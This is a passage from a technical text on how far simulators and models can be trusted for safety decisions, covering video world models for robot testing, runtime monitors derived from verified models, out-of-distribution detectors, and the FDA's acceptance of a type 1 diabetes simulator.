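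Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report an even higher correlation, 0.98, for the HF-WM model. They used 90 real sessions for each of six controllers and had GPT-5 judge the generated videos. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average. But the correlation is based on only six points, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 0.998.

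The test was also easier because Tu and colleagues gave HF-WM the movements that each controller had made in the real session, so the controllers never had to react to generated frames. In a closed loop, if the video wrongly showed a cup tipping over, the controller would reach for the fallen cup, and the rest of the run would show a situation that never arose. With recorded movements, the robot arm continues along its real path, which limits how far the video can go wrong.

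Tu and colleagues found further evidence that video models have trouble with failures. They inferred the robot's movements from the generated videos and compared them with the movements the model had been given. For OSCAR, an earlier model, the error was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. For HF-WM, the errors were 0.328 and 0.336. The team had trained HF-WM on altered movements, such as opening the gripper too soon, and rewarded it for videos that followed the movements and looked physically plausible. In one video generated before this training, the cup stayed in the air after the gripper opened.

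Other tests have given much lower correlations. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested five video models with three controllers on 17 tasks:

| Test | Controllers | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | 18 | One success rate per controller | 0.88 |
| HF-WM | 6 | One success rate per controller, over 90 sessions | 0.98 |
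| Scardecchia and Yang's five models | 3 | Success rates across controllers and tasks | 0.49 to 0.62 |

Averaging hides errors, which may explain part of the difference. A model that overestimates success at folding towels and underestimates it at stacking blocks can still predict a controller's overall success rate accurately. The result also depends on how much computing the tester uses. These models start each frame as random noise and refine it in steps. When Scardecchia and Yang reduced the number of steps from ten to two, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for three of the five models, while the best of the others reached 0.67.

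### Where and when the robot fails

A video model can predict how often a controller fails without predicting how it fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this for seven video models, mainly against RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. The test therefore mainly compares one kind of model with another, but testers can repeat a scene exactly in the simulator. The researchers ran five controllers on 20 tasks, 50 times each, and people labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong.

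DW05, the video model whose success rates correlated best with the simulator's, reached 0.597, but its correlation for how often each controller failed at each stage was only 0.052. Chance does not explain the low figure, because two runs of the simulator correlated at 0.942 for success and 0.903 for stages. In one task, where the robot had to arrange blocks by size, one controller failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulated runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In videos from another model, DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who trusted the videos would have worked on placing blocks when grasping was the more common failure.

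The researchers also looked for boundaries, where a small change to the scene makes a controller much less reliable. They moved, rotated or resized an object step by step and picked out 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which the simulated success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They measured the rates again with new random seeds to avoid mistaking lucky runs for a boundary. They then ran the same controllers in each of the seven video models, which gave 420 comparisons.

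The video model understated the change in 400 of the 420 cases (95.2%). In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Even the best model for each kind of change identified the condition in which the controller was less reliable only 59% to 76% of the time.

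The researchers chose pairs with large changes, which probably raised the 95.2% figure, because a model can't overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The figure shows that the models are insensitive to conditions that matter, but not by itself that they are too optimistic. A model that predicted failure on both sides of a boundary would also understate the change, although it would be too pessimistic. The evidence for optimism comes from the false successes that Yin and colleagues saw and from the weaker results on failed runs that Tu and colleagues measured. A model that is both insensitive and optimistic will show a robot working well in conditions where the real one fails.

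### Why a high correlation is not enough for safety

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation between predictions and real results. Suppose five controllers fail in 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of real trials, and a video model predicts 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model understates every failure rate by a factor of five. In Parker's terms, the model is adequate for choosing which controller to try first on a real robot, but not for deciding whether the best controller is safe enough to use near people.

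The success rates themselves can agree while the individual predictions are wrong. Suppose a controller fails in 100 of 1,000 real runs, and a video model that starts from the same 1,000 scenes also predicts 100 failures, but only 60 of them are the same runs:

| | Real failure | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 60 | 40 |
| Predicted success | 40 | 860 |

The model missed 40% of the failures, but comparing averages would not reveal this because both success rates are 90%. Averages could hide HF-WM's errors in the same way, since Tu and colleagues give no overall figure for how often it predicted a single session correctly.

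Success rates also give every failure the same weight. In a towel-folding test, dropping the towel and crushing someone's hand each count as one failure. If injuries like that happen once in 1,000 trials, 50 generated trials will probably not include one.

A safety comparison would pair each real run with a generated run from the same starting scene, with the controller reacting to the generated frames as it would in use. It would report the share of real failures that the model missed, separately for each kind of harm. It would also include pairs of conditions on either side of a known safety boundary, and report how often the model predicted success on the dangerous side. Where a failure can be measured on a scale, such as by how close a robot arm came to a person, it would compare those measurements as well as the outcomes.

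Ma and colleagues come closer to this than a correlation of averages does. They assembled 324,000 generated segments from entries to a public competition, mostly 20 to 30 per episode. People then graded each episode from 0 to 3, mainly on whether its outcome matched the real one. The grades showed that some measures of quality were misleading. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower grades, because a completely still video has a perfectly steady background but does not respond to the robot's actions. But an episode gets the same grade whether the model missed a real failure or predicted one that did not happen, so the average grade does not show how dangerous the model's errors are.

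Ma and colleagues also trained an AI model to do the grading, and its grades matched people's on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. This is good enough for ranking video models, but mismatches on about one video in eight would add too much error to a count of rare failures.

The number of real failures, not the number of trials, limits what such a comparison can establish. To be 95% confident that a video model misses fewer than 5% of failures, testers need it to predict all of 59 independent real failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If a controller fails once in 100 trials, producing that many failures would take about 5,900 real trials, or 236 hours at the rate Ma and colleagues cite. Better controllers would need even more trials. Testers can speed this up by provoking failures, for example by moving objects out of place or commanding the gripper to open early, but the result then applies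 only to the kinds of failure they provoked.

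## Run-time checks that a verified model still fits

Developers cannot provoke every kind of failure before a machine goes into use, so it may later meet conditions its model does not describe. Engineers can add a monitor, software that compares the machine's sensor readings with the model during operation and switches to a cautious fallback when the two disagree. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed in *ModelPlex* how to derive such a monitor from a verified model, and proved that the model's safety guarantee applies to the real machine as long as the monitor's checks pass.

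### A tank that must not overflow

Their running example is a water tank that overflows above a level of m litres. The controller measures the level, x, at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow, f, in litres per second. A positive flow fills the tank and a negative one drains it. The controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε. Even if it then waits the full ε seconds before its next decision, the level will not rise above m.

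It is easy to prove that this model never overflows. The real tank might, because its software has a bug or a valve sticks. An alarm that goes off when the level passes m would be too late, so Mitsch and Platzer check each step the tank takes:

1. Engineers prove that every run of the model is safe.
2. They write a second statement, that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones.
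3. A theorem prover simplifies this statement. It replaces the endless loop with a single cycle, because the monitor will run in every cycle, and replaces the differential equation for the water level with its solution. Whatever it cannot prove in advance for all values becomes the condition to check.
4. In each cycle, the machine puts its latest readings into the condition.
5. If the condition is false, the fallback takes over.

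For the tank, where t is the time since the last decision and a plus sign marks the newer readings, the condition is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of readings so far has met this condition. Then the model allows each step, so the tank's whole history is a run of the model. The proof covers every such run, so the current level is safe.

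The theorem prover derives the formula in advance, which is the slow step, so the machine only has to evaluate it at run time. For a ground robot, the formula that checks the controller's commands contains 108 arithmetic and logical operators, and KeYmaera X derived it in about 23 seconds.

### Checking commands, readings and predictions

Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors, which run at different moments:

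| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the software chooses a flow, before the valves move | The verified controller could have chosen this flow |
| Model monitor | At the start of the next cycle | The model can get from the previous readings to the new ones |
| Prediction monitor | Before the valves move | The tank stays safe until the next decision, even if the real flow differs from the chosen one by up to a stated bound |

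The simulation uses a tank with m = 1 litre and ε = 2 seconds. At a level of 0.6 litres, the highest permitted flow is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 litres per second. A faulty software command for 0.3 litres per second would raise the level to 1.2 litres in 2 seconds, so the controller monitor rejects it before the valves move.

Suppose the software commands a flow of 0.1 litres per second, which is allowed, but a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.05. After two seconds the level should be 0.8 litres, but it is 0.9. The controller monitor cannot detect this because the command was correct, but the model monitor detects it while the fallback still has time to drain the tank. Mitsch and Platzer simulated an extra inflow of the same size and got this result.

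If the same fault begins when the level is 0.9 litres, the software may command a flow of 0.05, and the level reaches 1.1 litres before the next reading. The model monitor detects the fault only after the tank has overflowed.

The prediction monitor can prevent an overflow if engineers know how large the extra inflow can get. With a bound of 0.05 litres per second, the monitor requires 0.9 + 2(f + 0.05) ≤ 1, so at 0.9 litres the software may not add any water. But if the extra inflow is 0.1 litres per second, the tank overflows even if the software adds no water. The proof therefore depends on the bound, which engineers have to validate like any other part of the model. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety between readings without such a bound.

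### Noisy sensors and quantities nobody measures

The condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ requires perfect sensors. With real sensors, it would fail in almost every cycle and trigger the fallback. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore check whether some possible true values close to the readings would fit the model. This requires knowing the largest error a working sensor can make.

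Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 litres. A reading of 0.6 litres then means a true level between 0.55 and 0.65, and the controller must choose a flow that is safe for every level in that range. The flow limit falls from 0.2 to (1 − 0.65)/2 = 0.175 litres per second. The model monitor now accepts a new reading up to 0.1 litres from the expected one, since both readings may be wrong by 0.05 in opposite directions.

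With this tolerance, the monitor no longer detects the faulty valve. The second reading is 0.9 litres instead of 0.8, which is just within the tolerance. If the software then drains the tank at 0.1 litres per second, the level should fall by 0.2 litres in two seconds but falls by only 0.1, which the monitor also accepts. The monitor compares only two readings at a time, so the error can grow indefinitely.

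A second version of the monitor keeps a running range of possible true levels. In each cycle it shifts the range by the expected change and discards any level that the new reading rules out:

| Reading | Levels the reading allows | Levels predicted from the previous range | Levels that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.85 |
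| 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.65 | None |

No true level fits all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the same problem with an aircraft that measures another aircraft's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. When the measurements started to drift, the monitor that compares pairs accepted two of them and raised an alarm only at the third, which differed from the previous one by more than 0.2.

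Some quantities have no sensor. A car's software may command an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but the car accelerates less if its wheels slip, and it measures only its speed. If the model allows the real acceleration to differ from the command by up to 0.5, the monitor checks whether some value between 1.5 and 2.5 could have produced the measured change in speed. A gain of 1.7 metres per second after one second passes this check, but a gain of 1 fails it.

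These proofs assume that the sensors stay within their stated error, and the monitor cannot always detect when they do not. If the level sensor always reads 0.1 litres too low, every rise and fall still matches the model, so the monitor never raises an alarm and the tank can overflow while the sensor reads 0.9 litres.

### Tests on a small robot

A monitor is also a program, so it can have bugs or rounding errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) connects several theorem provers and a verified compiler to turn a verified model into machine code, with a proof for each step. The code stores each quantity as a range between two whole numbers. If a range is too wide to tell whether a command is safe, the code uses the fallback.

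They tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. In the model, the robot drives at up to 25 centimetres per second, makes a decision at least every 0.22 seconds and can stop instantly. It may therefore keep driving only if it is at least 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 centimetres from an obstacle. The real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed, so they built a safety margin into the distance reading.

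The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at speeds from 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One of the two controllers tested was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed an obstacle that moved away.

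The model does not include moving obstacles, so a strict monitor would have raised an alarm in both tests. Bohrer and colleagues used a looser check, which requires only that the robot is still far enough away to be safe until its next decision. At full speed, 0.2 seconds after the last decision, that distance is 25 × (0.22 − 0.2) = 0.5 centimetres. If someone moved an obstacle from 60 centimetres away to 20 centimetres away between two readings, the check would still pass.

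The looser check is sensible because it ignores deviations that do not threaten safety. But it also accepts many movements that the model forbids, so the lack of excessive alarms, which Bohrer and colleagues suggest helps validate the model, is weak evidence.

When the check on the surroundings fails, the program can no longer guarantee safety, and any recovery is a best effort. The team simulated a malicious obstacle, and the monitor detected the breach. They write that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but in the plot's caption they attribute a collision to the environment.

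The proof also doesn't cover the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. Users have to write this code, and the proof assumes that it works. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of connecting code. The laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and a monitor cannot respond to an obstacle that is missing from its readings.

### When an alarm does not help

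A rejected command has no physical effect, so replacing it with a safe one always works in the model. A breach of the model's physics is harder to recover from. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the fallback restores safety in the model if it starts where the breach begins, but a real machine detects the breach only at its next reading.

An alarm can come too late to help, as it would for the braking car from the first section. On ice, the car's speed falls by only 0.1 metres per second in the first tenth of a second of braking, while its model predicts a fall of at least 0.8. A monitor would detect the mismatch immediately. But the car then has at most 25 metres left and needs almost 200 to stop, and the fallback is to brake, which it is already doing. To help, a monitor would have to detect the ice earlier, for example from a brief test of the brakes while the road ahead is clear.

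A fallback also depends on assumptions. If the tank's monitor raises an alarm because the inlet valve is stuck open, a fallback that closes that valve will not work. The proof that the fallback is safe applies to a tank with working valves, and the alarm is evidence that a valve has failed. A separate drain that has its own power supply and shares no parts with the inlet would be a better fallback.

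A monitor checks only the variables in its model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the guarantee still holds when quantities that don't matter to the model change, such as the water's temperature. This is useful because the monitor would otherwise raise an alarm whenever the temperature changed harmlessly. But whoever writes the model decides which quantities matter. If the water gets hot enough to soften the tank's wall, the monitor accepts every level reading until the wall fails. For the same reason, a monitor derived from the x86-TSO memory model would not detect a Spectre attack, which leaks data through a cache that the model leaves out.

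### Cameras and unfamiliar images

A controller monitor works just as well when a neural network chooses the commands, because it checks each command regardless of how the software produced it. Platzer describes work that puts reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, inside such a verified monitor.

Neural networks that interpret camera images are much harder to monitor. Engineers can write an equation for how a car's distance from a pedestrian changes, but not for which images contain a pedestrian, so a theorem prover cannot derive a condition for a monitor to check. If the network reports an empty road when someone is standing in it, a monitor that uses the network's output will detect no inconsistency and let the car drive on.

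Engineers use statistical detectors instead. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that current conditions differ from those on which a model was built or tested. A detector gives each image a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the most similar training images, measured on the network's internal features. Engineers can then control the false-alarm rate with the same idea as split conformal prediction, which the section on robot motion used to bound a model's errors:

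1. They set aside K familiar images that the network did not train on, and compute their scores.
2. For each new image, they count how many of the K scores are at least as high as the new one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is called a p-value.
3. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is at most α, the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept.

With K = 999 and α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when at most nine of the 999 familiar images look at least as unusual as the new one. As with the robot's error bounds, this limits the average chance of a false alarm to 1% if new familiar images come from the same distribution as the 999. For a camera that takes ten images a second, a 1% rate means 360 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one an hour, engineers would need α = 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 familiar images.

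The method does not control the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that cause no alarm. A detector that scored images at random would have the same 1% false-alarm rate but miss 99% of the unfamiliar images.

A better score can reduce the misses, but Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data well in general. One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose 1% of a car's training images show fog, and wildfire smoke looks the same on camera. A good detector should raise an alarm at such images where fires are common, but not where there are none. The training images are the same in both places, so a detector that learns only from them must do badly in one of the two. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, so engineers may still succeed if they can restrict which kinds of unfamiliar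 data will occur.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) criticises the scores that detectors use to identify unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors treat an image as unfamiliar when the network assigns no label a high probability. But a blurred photograph of an ordinary van can leave a network undecided between "car" and "lorry", even if vans were common in its training data. The network can also give an overturned boat on the road a 99% probability of being a lorry because the boat is large and has flat sides. Scores based on the network's internal features have a similar weakness, because training favours features that separate the known categories, and those features may be the same for the boat and a lorry.

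A car's developers may reasonably care more about whether the network is about to make a mistake than about whether an image is unfamiliar. A low probability for every label is useful evidence of a likely mistake, and the car should slow down for the blurred van as well. But this does not help with the boat, where the network is wrong and its output does not show it. The weather networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones failed in the same way.

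### How misses and false alarms add up

How much danger a detector leaves depends on its miss rate and on how often unfamiliar conditions occur. Suppose a car meets unfamiliar conditions in one hour of driving out of 1,000. Its detector misses 5% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the familiar ones. Over 100,000 hours, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions (100 hours) | 95 | 5 |
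| Familiar conditions (99,900 hours) | 999 | 98,901 |

The car drives through unfamiliar conditions without an alarm for one hour in 20,000. If one in ten of these hours ends in a crash, the missed conditions cause one crash per 200,000 hours of driving. If the company starts a service in a region where one hour in 20 is unfamiliar, the same detector misses one hour of driving in 400, and the crash rate from this cause rises fiftyfold. This increase would not show up in the detector's published error rates, because the detector itself has not changed.

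About 91% of the alarms in the table are false. If the fallback is to stop at the roadside, the car makes 999 unnecessary stops for every 95 useful ones, and stopping beside a motorway is also risky. A higher alarm threshold would reduce unnecessary stops but cause more misses.

Checking more images helps less when the images are nearly identical. If a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing 20 in a row is less than one in a trillion trillion. But 20 images of the same overturned boat, taken within two seconds, are so similar that a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

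Engineers also have to measure the miss rate, which is much harder than measuring false alarms. They can collect familiar images by driving around, but they have to choose the unfamiliar ones. For example, they might train a network without images of snow and then test the detector on snow scenes. As with the video models' missed failures, 59 independent scenes without a miss would support a miss rate below 5% for similar scenes, but engineers cannot assume the same rate for overturned boats or anything else they did not think to test.

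## The diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal trials

Regulators often have to decide whether to rely on a model before anyone has tested it in all the conditions that matter. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. In the human trials that followed, patients had low blood sugar much more often than the simulated patients did.

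People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, a hormone that makes the body's tissues take up more glucose from the blood and the liver release less. Treatment aims to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. High levels damage blood vessels over years, but low levels can kill much sooner because the brain depends on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and software, called the controller, that chooses each dose.

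### From 204 healthy people to 300 virtual patients

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator that a developer connects to the controller under test. The simulator has three parts. The first models glucose and insulin in the body, the second reproduces the errors of three commercial sensors, and the third models two pumps and the delay before insulin under the skin reaches the blood.

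The model of the body has 26 adjustable parameters. In it, the rate at which blood glucose changes is

glucose from food + glucose from the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues.

Tissues such as muscle and fat use glucose at a rate of

(a + bX)G / (c + G),

where G is the amount of glucose in those tissues and X is the delayed effect of insulin. The parameter b measures how sensitive the patient's tissues are to insulin.

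A dose that suits the average patient can be dangerous for a very sensitive one, so the developers needed simulated patients who differed realistically. Measurements of blood glucose and insulin alone don't determine the parameters, because glucose can rise either when the liver releases more or when the tissues use less. O'Hagan's machine had the same problem with efficiency and friction. The developers solved it with data from 204 people without diabetes, as Visentin (2016) explains in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*. Each person ate a meal containing a tracer, a labelled substance that researchers can follow through the body, and received two more tracers through a vein during the test. Researchers could then estimate separately how much glucose came from the meal, how much from the liver and how much the tissues used. The developers fitted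 each process to its own data, which gave 204 sets of parameters, and calculated the parameters' averages and how they varied together.

No comparable data existed for people with diabetes. The developers therefore replaced the body's own insulin with insulin from a pump and raised the liver's average glucose output. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that they also assumed patients with diabetes differ from one another as much as healthy people do. The variety among the virtual patients is therefore only partly measured. The developers drew 100 virtual adults at random from the resulting distribution. For 100 children and 100 adolescents, they shifted the averages, making children more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents less sensitive.

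### Early checks

Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients:

| Size of error (mg/dL) | Real sensors | Simulated sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| 10 to 20 | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| 20 to 30 | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Over 30 | 2.3% | 2.8% |

A statistical test found no significant difference between the simulated and real sensor errors, but it did not account for the order of the errors. Order matters because a sensor that reads 25 too high for two hours is more dangerous than one that reads 25 too high occasionally. Successive errors in the simulator depend on each other, but the test could not show whether that dependence is realistic.

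The developers also report that the virtual patients reproduced three kinds of clinical data: the variation in insulin's effect among real patients, the glucose curves of children in a clinical trial, and the curves of adults in whom researchers had induced moderately low glucose. They give no figures for how close the match was. Visentin, whose doctoral adviser was one of the developers, wrote that when his project began, nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes. The two accounts may differ over what counts as validation, since reproducing typical curves is a much weaker test than replaying individual patients' meals and doses.

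Developers valued the simulator mainly because it let them run experiments nobody would try on a person. In one, a faulty pump emptied its whole reservoir of 300 units of insulin at full speed. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient very sensitive to insulin, but took over two hours in a very insensitive one. A developer could use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm must sound. But by 37.5 minutes the pump had delivered about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult uses in a day. The data behind the model came from people digesting a meal, so this experiment was far outside its tested range.

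### What the FDA accepted

The FDA accepted the simulator as a replacement for animal trials of controllers, but not for human trials. In April 2008, the agency allowed a human trial of a controller whose safety and effectiveness researchers had tested only in simulation. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that it was premature to claim FDA approval for the simulator, and that good results in it do not guarantee good results in patients. The simulator was meant to test extreme situations and rule out bad controllers.

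They argued that 300 virtual patients probably represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals does. This is plausible, and it means the simulator had to be better than the animal trials it replaced, a lower standard than accuracy. But they did not compare how well each method had predicted results in people.

The acceptance was also narrower than many users assumed. Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for simulating a single meal. By then, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 version.

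### Low blood sugar in real patients

The simulator made some correct predictions. In simulations, one type of controller tended to give too much insulin and cause low glucose a few hours after a meal, as researchers had already seen in real patients. But according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, low glucose was much more frequent in trials of automatic controllers than in the simulations. The simulator was meant to screen out dangerous controllers, and this error could make them look safer than they were.

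Part of the error was structural. New data showed that insulin's effect grows when glucose is low, so glucose that is already falling falls further. In the 2013 version, the developers replaced the term bX in the equation for the tissues with

bX(1 + r × risk).

Here r is a new parameter. The risk is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal level, rises as glucose drops to 60, and stays constant below that. The revised simulator also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when blood glucose is low, and lowers the average normal glucose level from 140 to 120.

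The developers tested the new term in a simpler model, without glucagon, using data from 32 patients whose glucose had been lowered to 50. They fitted the model to the data down to 60 and predicted the rest. Real glucose levels were higher than predicted, as the developers had expected, because the simpler model left out the body's defences against low glucose. This is weak support for the new term, since a term that made insulin too strong would also have made the predictions too low.

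Visentin ran a more direct test with 24 adults, who each ate dinner and breakfast in each of two hospital stays, giving 96 glucose curves. For each curve, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin, and picked the one whose glucose matched best. He then graded the match point by point with a method doctors use for glucose sensors. The method separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. With the 2013 version, 86.4% of points were accurate or harmlessly wrong at low glucose, 99.9% in the normal range and 99.2% at high glucose. The 2008 version did about as well in the normal and high ranges but worse at low glucose.

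Choosing the best match from 100 virtual patients makes this an easy test to pass. If each virtual patient had only a 5% chance of matching a real curve by luck, and these chances were independent, at least one of the 100 would match 99.4% of the time. The result shows that most real patients have a similar virtual patient in the simulator, but not that the simulator contains each kind of patient in the right proportion. Even with the best match chosen, about one in seven points at low glucose, where accuracy matters most, was seriously wrong.

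The virtual patients also received the doses recorded in the trial, much as Tu and colleagues gave their video model the recorded movements of a real robot. Visentin's test therefore could not show how far errors would grow once a controller chose the doses.

The virtual adults may also differ from real ones as a group. In the 2013 version, they need on average one unit of insulin for every 15.9 grams of carbohydrate, and Dalla Man and colleagues write that the simulated distribution reproduces the one in real patients. But 20 real patients in later work by Visentin needed on average one unit for every 8.6 grams, with a standard deviation of 2.1. For a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, the average real patient would need 5.8 units and the average virtual one 3.1. That gap is large, though the 20 patients all came from one study at the Mayo Clinic and may not be typical.

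### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

Both early versions of the simulator kept every parameter constant through the day, so a virtual patient responded to the same meal in the same way at any hour, whereas real patients' responses vary. When Visentin fitted the model to 47 patients over 23-hour hospital stays, he had to let insulin sensitivity and the speed of digestion change between meals.

With this change, the model followed the patients' glucose well, and the fitted parameters had a distribution similar to the simulator's. Visentin took this similarity as evidence for the simulator, but his fitting method guaranteed some of it. Glucose and insulin measurements could not determine so many parameters, so he used a Bayesian fit with the simulator's distribution as the starting assumption. When the data barely constrain a parameter, its fitted value stays close to the starting assumption.

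To model changes through the day, Visentin used the tracer measurements from the 20 Mayo Clinic patients. The patients were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. He sorted them into seven daily patterns, with about three people per pattern, and assigned one pattern to each virtual patient. The simulated patients then had higher glucose after breakfast, as the real ones did. Because the patterns came from the same 20 people, this result showed that the change worked as intended but was not an independent test.

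Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, presented a version with these daily changes. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) still used a commercial version in which insulin sensitivity did not vary through the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients subjected to aerobic physical activity* (2022) notes that the simulator also does not model exercise.

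### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published ASME V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. The FDA recommends it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Under the standard, a developer first states the question the model will help answer and exactly how they will use the model. They then judge the model's influence (how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence) and how serious the consequence of a wrong decision would be. The greater the influence and the more serious the consequence, the stronger the evidence for the model must be. They also set a goal for each kind of evidence, such as the accuracy of the inputs, the number of test subjects and how closely the tests resemble the intended use.

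The FDA accepted the diabetes simulator ten years before this standard existed, but the rule is easy to apply to it. Compare the supervised trials that the FDA allowed with an imaginary proposal to sell a controller without any human trial:

| | Supervised hospital trial | Sale without a human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the simulator | High: it replaces the animal trials | Higher still: it replaces all trials |
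| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low glucose that staff can detect and treat | Low glucose in thousands of people at home, some of them asleep |
| Evidence needed | The simulator rejects controllers that quickly cause dangerous lows in a wide range of patients | The simulator predicts how often dangerous lows happen over months, including during exercise and illness, at every age |

While the 24 adults in Visentin's first test were in hospital, staff took their blood every 30 minutes, or every 15 when glucose was low or about to be. With patients supervised this closely, the FDA could reasonably rely on a simulator that understated low glucose. The same simulator would be nowhere near good enough for the imaginary proposal, because the FDA had accepted its early versions for one meal, Visentin's tests covered only adults, and the 2013 version was least accurate at low glucose.

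Researchers sometimes cite the acceptance for uses it did not cover. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests a controller that learns by trial and error. The paper describes the Virginia and Padova simulator as FDA-approved and highly reliable, but uses Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation, with ten virtual adults and ten children. If a type of patient makes up 10% of adults, a random group of ten adults has a 35% chance of including none of them. Under the rule, using a different program with fewer patients to test a new kind of controller would require its own assessment.

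The 2023 guidance covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. That draft also bases the required evidence on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

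### Grades instead of probabilities

A developer who meets every goal under V&V 40 still can't say whether the simulator lets through one dangerous controller in ten or one in ten thousand. Meeting the goals supports a judgement that the evidence is good enough, but nobody can use that judgement to calculate risk. The developer also proposes the goals, much as NASA's projects choose their own validation level, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

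One defence of the rule is that requiring a probability would often lead people to invent one. To estimate how often the simulator lets through a dangerous controller, the FDA would need a record of many controllers that passed in simulation and then went through human trials. If there were 20 such controllers and none had proved dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to similar controllers and an unchanged simulator. Setting separate goals at least makes clear which evidence is missing, such as tests during exercise.

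Testing in stages also reduces the harm from a wrong judgement. Researchers move from simulation to closely supervised patients and only later to patients at home, and can correct the model with measurements from each stage. The diabetes simulator's developers corrected it this way when trials showed that it understated low glucose. But an early stage can reveal only fairly common errors. Visentin's 24 patients spent a combined 48 nights in hospital, so a fault that causes a dangerous low once in 100,000 nights would almost certainly not have appeared.

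## How much evidence a one-in-a-billion claim needs

A fault that harms someone once in 100,000 nights would have gone undetected in Visentin's hospital trial, and airliner makers have to rule out much rarer failures. US rules require any system failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on meeting this requirement, the FAA interprets the phrase as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

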